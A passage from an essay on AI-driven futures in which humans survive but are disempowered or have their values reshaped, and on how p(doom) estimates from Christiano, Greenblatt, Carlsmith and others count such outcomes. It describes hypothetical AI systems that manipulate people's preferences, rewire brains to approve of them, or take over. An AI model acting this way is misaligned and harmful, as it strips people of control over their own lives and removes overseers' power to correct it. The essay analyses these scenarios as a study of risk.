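Nozick's own view avoids the difficulty. By 1989 he held that connection with reality is "important whether or not we desire it". On this view, an AI that made people indifferent to the truth would make the loss of that connection harder to notice but no smaller. But the view also lets outsiders overrule people about their own lives, and those outsiders need a good account of why they are entitled to do so.

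Work on adaptive preferences offers one such account. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. The fox copes by changing its mind without noticing, and Elster doubted that satisfying such a preference indicates much about welfare. He contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want what one can have. He also distinguished it from manipulation by others, which is closer to B because the AI selects the preferences as well as the options.

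In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in rural India who had no reliable clean water and didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme showed them alternatives, they began demanding better services. Nussbaum judges such lives by a list of central capabilities, things a person should be able to do and be, instead of by how satisfied people are. B could provide some of these in abundance, such as bodily health and friendship, but it does badly on the ability to reflect critically on one's own idea of a good life and to take part in political choices.

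The comparison has limits. A doctor could confirm that the women were malnourished, whatever they thought, but the people of B may be in perfect health, and what they lack is in dispute. The women also came to agree with Nussbaum's judgement once they had seen an alternative, and a judgement about B may never get that kind of support.

That suggests a different test, based on what people would want if they had full information and thought it over carefully. Many of B's inhabitants might be appalled to learn that an AI had given them their politics to keep them quiet. If so, B fails by their own standards. But if the AI has also taught them to value its guidance, careful reflection might only confirm their approval. We could start the reflection from the values people had before the manipulation, but anyone born into B has no such values. To apply the test to them, we would need to assume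 which starting values are legitimate, and the test itself can't justify that assumption.

### Aliens who would abolish pain

Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) considers changing people's preferences without deceiving them. A human spaceship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and consider this central to morality. The Super Happy People have abolished suffering among themselves and are horrified that humans let their children feel pain. They propose a compromise in which humans would lose pain and embarrassment, the Babyeaters would eat their young only before they became conscious, and all three species would take on some of the others' values. In one ending humanity accepts, and in the other the crew blow up a star, killing billions of people, to cut the Super Happy People off from the rest of humanity.

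The aliens are open about what they intend, and the altered humans would be glad of the change. A hedonist should therefore welcome the offer, as should anyone who counts only the wants people have at the time. But the crew who refuse know exactly what they are refusing, so their preference against the change is about as informed as a preference can be.

But the same crew want to stop the Babyeaters from eating their children, even though the Babyeaters sincerely approve of it. If human values deserve protection simply because humans endorse them, Babyeater values deserve the same protection. To protect human values but not Babyeater values, one has to argue that human values are better, or that the eaten children have a claim that outweighs their parents' approval. The Super Happy People make much the same argument about human children in pain.

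The altered humanity also may not have lost most of what matters, since its members could still love, learn and make things. A reader could agree that the aliens have no right to impose the change and still think that killing billions to prevent it was the greater disaster.

### Doesn't upbringing do the same?

Nobody chooses their first values. Parents, schools and advertisers shape what we want, often before we can judge. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) accepts this, noting that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures, but argues that we can still compare cultures by how well people fare in them.

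B differs from an ordinary childhood more in what happens afterwards than in whether judgement is bypassed, because a toddler has little judgement to bypass. Most children grow up to meet people who disagree with their parents, and many change their minds. Parents usually want them to be able to. In B, one system shapes everyone and has reason to hide alternatives. A closed sect that punishes doubt does something similar on a small scale, so the difference between upbringing and manipulation is one of degree.

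Kulveit and colleagues add another difference, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Cultures have always needed people to sustain them, so beliefs that badly damaged their followers tended to disappear when the community holding them lost out to others. This put a rough limit on the harm. If AIs can produce and spread culture without us, a harmful ideology can survive without healthy believers.

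### Could they find their way back?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, argued in 2018 that even a well-meaning AI might corrupt human values. Image-recognition software can fail badly on pictures unlike those it learned from, and Dai suspects that human judgement has similar weak spots. An AI searching for whatever we would like most might in effect search for those weak spots and produce an irresistible entertainment or a persuasive but mistaken moral argument, possibly at our own request.

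Dai also expects deliberate manipulation to be easier than defence. A manipulator can measure success by checking whether the target has adopted the desired view, but a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. One reply is that people can check their gut reactions against explicit reasoning. Dai grants that this often protects us from one another, but doubts that it would work against much more powerful persuasion, since intuition and reasoning can go wrong in the same direction.

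Corrupted values needn't be permanent. Societies change their minds, and a generation that still controlled its institutions could act on the change. Kulveit and colleagues explain how it might lose that control without any AI planning a takeover. States and companies now have to give ordinary people some attention because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, strikes and boycotts lose their force. Elections may continue while officials rely on AI to draft and explain the laws, and automated policing could stop protests before they begin.

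Attempts to repair one institution may weaken another. If governments support people whom AI has put out of work, those people depend on the state more than it depends on them. If governments police AI-made culture to protect citizens from manipulation, they gain power over what citizens think. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, and they call this an existential catastrophe even if nobody's quality of life falls below today's level. In that case, they count the loss of humanity's power to direct resources to its own ends as the catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about how people's lives go would need a further argument that most of the value had been lost.

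The case for irreversibility also depends on AI continuing to advance. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of gradual-disempowerment scenarios. If progress stalled while employers and governments still needed people, people would keep some of their bargaining power.

Future B is hardest to escape when both kinds of loss occur together. People who have lost power but still resent the loss will keep looking for a way to regain it, while people who have come to love their situation but still control the machines might have grandchildren who object and use that control to change it. For B to last, the AI has to keep shaping each new generation, and nobody who objects can have the means to stop it.

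## Do estimates of the probability of doom include these futures?

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI leads to disaster, but people define doom differently. Some mean the death of everyone, while others mean an AI takeover, in which AI systems that don't share human values govern the world, whether or not humans die. Future A is doom only in the second sense, and so is future B if an AI is in charge. Most of the estimates in the news during 2026 were about death, so they don't include either future.

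### Estimates that count deaths

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within a decade (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% for human extinction, with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, reportedly at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave extinction a probability of at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

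All four mean extinction, but their numbers still can't be ranked. If Williams thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the risk completely, his 70% would be 35% overall.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", short for existential risk, to mean only extinction caused by AI. He calculates that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of this by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. The calculation depends on his definition, because reducing the probability of A by the same amount might save no lives at all. Anyone arguing for that reduction would need a view about what drugged lives are worth.

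Organised forecasts tend to count deaths too, because deaths are easy to check. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, and in mid-2026 it asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that these rise to 1% and 5% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. A would not count as such a catastrophe, because the AI in A keeps everyone fed and safe.

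The panel's other questions don't reliably capture these futures either. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A might qualify because the whole workforce has stopped working, but B might not, because its economy could be booming. Another question asked how many of the ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. People in B still vote, so their countries could be classified as democracies.

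In September 2026 the institute also launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which several AI models search the web and submit new probabilities every week. According to Harford, the smallest disasters they forecast would kill a thousand people or cost £1 billion, and the largest would kill a tenth of humanity. Their forecasts for AI killing roughly a billion people were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Hubinger gives a higher probability to a far worse event, with a deadline earlier than 2050, so changing the definition of doom would not remove the disagreement.

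Forecasters can consider outcomes other than deaths and still miss A and B. The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a 2023 project that brought together sceptics and people worried about AI, counted very low self-reported wellbeing as a bad outcome, along with extinction and major declines in population. That would include many miserable dystopias, but people in A would presumably report extremely high wellbeing if they could answer a survey, and people in B might report nearly as much.

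### Estimates that include disempowerment

In February 2026, before a summit on existential risk, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The attendees were leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, so most already considered the risk serious enough to build a career on. One critic estimated that the people invited represented only about 30% of the thinking on the subject.

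Some of the spread probably comes from the wording. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought would not necessarily make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if "reflected human preferences maintain a major influence on the future", even with no present-day humans around. A third asked how much control most of us have over our own time even now.

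It is unclear how the second of these respondents should treat B, because the AI there might faithfully carry out what people want after deciding what they will want. Human preferences would then have a major influence in a formal sense. The word "reflected" is presumably meant to exclude such cases, but, as with the full-information test for adaptive preferences, it does so only if the AI hasn't also shaped how people reflect.

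The largest survey of AI researchers shows the same problem. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* later published the results. The data are three years old and are weak evidence of what researchers believe now, but the wordings are still instructive. When asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5%. When asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control advanced AI, they gave a median of 10%. Together these medians are incoherent, because loss of control is only one way AI advances could produce the outcome.

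In another question in that survey, respondents divided 100% among possible long-run effects of AI, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The question doesn't mention disempowerment, so whether A belongs in the worst category depends entirely on the respondent's values. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

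More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). That can't be converted into a p(doom), since a person might want a slowdown because they fear death, disempowerment or something much milder.

The table sets these estimates beside figures from two safety researchers, Paul Christiano and Buck Shlegeris, who keep takeover and death apart.

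| Who and when | Event | Probability | Does A count? | Does B count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026, quoted by Harford | "AI could kill all humans", within a decade | Over 10% | No | No |
| AIRO, autumn 2026, reported by Harford | AI kills about a billion people | Under 0.5% by 2030, under 5% by 2050 | No | No |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe; over 10% of people die within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 | No | No |
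| Summit attendees, February 2026 | "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" | Median 25%, mean 34% | Yes | Usually, but some respondents might disagree |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by AI advances | Median 5% | Probably | Only if it is as severe as extinction |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | The same, caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI | Median 10% | Probably | Only if it is as severe as extinction |
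| Christiano, 2023 | "most humans die within 10 years of building powerful AI" | 20% | No | No |
| Christiano, 2023 | "AI takeover" | 22% | Yes | Yes, if AI systems govern |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity has "irreversibly messed up our future" within 10 years of building powerful AI | 46% | Yes | Yes |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | "AI takeover in the next ten years" | 35% | Yes | Yes, if AI systems govern |

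### Christiano's three answers

Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, published his figures in 2023 because people had misinterpreted numbers he gave on a podcast. By powerful AI he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22%, with 15% from systems that humans build and 7% from systems that those AIs build later. He estimated that most humans would die in half of these takeovers, which accounts for 11 of the 22 points. He added 9% for most humans dying in some other way, such as a more destructive war, and 15% for humanity ruining its future without a takeover or mass death, for instance by "driving ourselves crazy" or creating a permanent dystopia.

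| Outcome | Most people die | Most people live | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Mass death without a takeover | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Future spoiled in some other way | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 20 | 26 | 46 |

So more than half of his 46% is futures in which most people live, at least for the first ten years. "Most" means more than half of humanity, so the 20% is a probability of mass death, which isn't quite the same as extinction. Christiano also warned that his numbers have about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. The 26-point gap between his two estimates is therefore rough too.

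He didn't estimate how many of the 26 points look like A or B. Takeover with survivors could mean universal sedation, or people living much as they do now on a planet they no longer run. He thought a takeover need not be objectively terrible. "Driving ourselves crazy" sounds more like B, with no AI in charge. One reader asked for a breakdown, noting the enormous difference between Orwell's *1984* and maximally efficient torture.

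Christiano sounded more urgent in September 2026, when he said he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports this as support for the warning about extinction. But the statement describes losing control, which people could survive, and includes no probability to compare with the 22%.

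### From takeover to extinction

Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave his 35% in a comment on the summit survey. He said he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen to people after a takeover. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover by misaligned AI would have about a 25% chance of causing literal extinction, and would kill about half of the people now alive on average.

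Multiplying the two (0.35 × 0.25) gives about a 9% chance of a takeover in the next ten years that leads to extinction. The chance that a takeover in that period kills any particular person is about 17.5%. Someone with these beliefs could therefore give a p(doom) of 9% or 35%, depending on what they meant by doom.

The 9% isn't comparable with Hubinger's figure, though, because Greenblatt counts extinction up to 300 years after the takeover. Only the takeover has to happen within the decade.

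Greenblatt also defines death unusually. He counts a person as dead if an AI alters them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as dying, or that makes them an extremely different person. His example is an AI that "rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it". The 9% therefore includes the most extreme version of B, even though everyone is still biologically alive. It also includes A if people would have considered permanent sedation as bad as death. But people count as alive if the AI boils the oceans and keeps them in a shelter with their minds intact, or if they willingly let it scan and upload their brains.

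This works for the people an AI alters, but it is less clear whether it works for their descendants. Children born into B are human and nobody has turned them into different people, so on a strict reading the species hasn't died out.

Greenblatt thinks deliberate rewiring is unlikely. He estimates a 25% chance of human extinction if AIs take over. About 15 of those percentage points come from industrial expansion, in which the AIs use up the Earth and people die as a side effect, and another 5 or so come from the struggle for power itself. Only about 4 come from AIs that actively want to kill people or do something equivalent to them, a category that includes rewiring. In most of his scenarios with survivors, the AIs keep people alive because doing so takes few resources, probably less than a billionth of what they will eventually have. An AI with so little interest in humans might have no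 reason to drug or reshape them.

A reader of Greenblatt's post expected the opposite. This reader thought that if an AI took over and its goals still included some concern for humans, the result would nearly always be a hollow imitation, such as crude simulated humans constantly praising it. If so, a larger share of the futures with "survivors" would resemble A or B, or something emptier.

### Disempowerment as a separate premise

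In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith broke the argument for existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, conditional on the ones before it. The first five lead from the possibility of building capable, goal-directed AI to the disempowerment of roughly all of humanity. He gave them 65%, 80%, 40%, 65% and 40%, which multiply to about 5.4%. He gave 95% to the sixth premise, that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which brought the total to about 5%. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

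The sixth premise is useful because people can disagree about it while agreeing about the other five. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's first five probabilities but thought half of the disempowered futures would be good enough not to be existential catastrophes would get 2.7% instead of 5.1%. The summit respondents who wouldn't call disempowerment a catastrophe in itself were in effect giving this premise a lower probability. Nobody can tell how much lower, because the organisers asked about extinction and disempowerment together.

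### Should one number cover both?

Christiano and Greenblatt both think the odds of death versus survival have little effect on what they should work on. Christiano says it matters whether the chance that everyone dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it doesn't much change his priorities, because a world run by AIs that hardly care about humans looks bad for humans anyway. Greenblatt says that even moving from a 10% to a 90% chance of extinction given takeover probably shouldn't change one's actions much, because takeover would disempower humanity either way and probably make the long-run future much worse.

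That is reasonable for people who care mainly about the long run and already work on preventing takeover. It is less convincing for someone who cares mostly about people now alive, for whom the difference between dying and living under AI rule may matter more than almost anything else. Greenblatt himself mentions that the difference matters for some work, such as preventing takeover attempts that would fail but could kill huge numbers of people, for example through a pandemic. That work would save lives even if a takeover succeeded later.

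The case against a single number is stronger when the audience is the public, because most people take "doom" to mean death. Even specialists get confused. One reader of Christiano's 2023 post, whose own estimate for an irreversibly spoiled future was 80–90%, had believed that Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could easily include futures with survivors, but the Forecasting Research Institute writes that he has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction.

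Narrow wordings can instead make readers too optimistic. AIRO puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 below 5%, which may reassure someone about AI in general, but the figure would be no higher if A were certain. Publishing separate probabilities for death and disempowerment, as Christiano did, fixes much of this problem but still leaves out how good the futures are in which humanity survives.

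In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a scale that grades outcomes by their value, regardless of who survives. The top grade, "strong utopia", requires at least 95% of the future's potential value. The next two grades are "weak utopia" and "pretty good". A "pretty good" outcome is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022. "Conscious meh" and "unconscious meh" are worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and they differ in whether the future contains much conscious experience. The two lowest grades are dystopias, which are worse than an empty universe.

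If the AI in A turns the stars into paperclips, the outcome is an "unconscious meh", the same grade as if the AI had killed everyone first, because eight billion blissful people add a negligible amount of experience on this scale. If it fills the stars with bliss, Yudkowsky would probably call the result a "conscious meh", and a hedonist might call it a "strong utopia".
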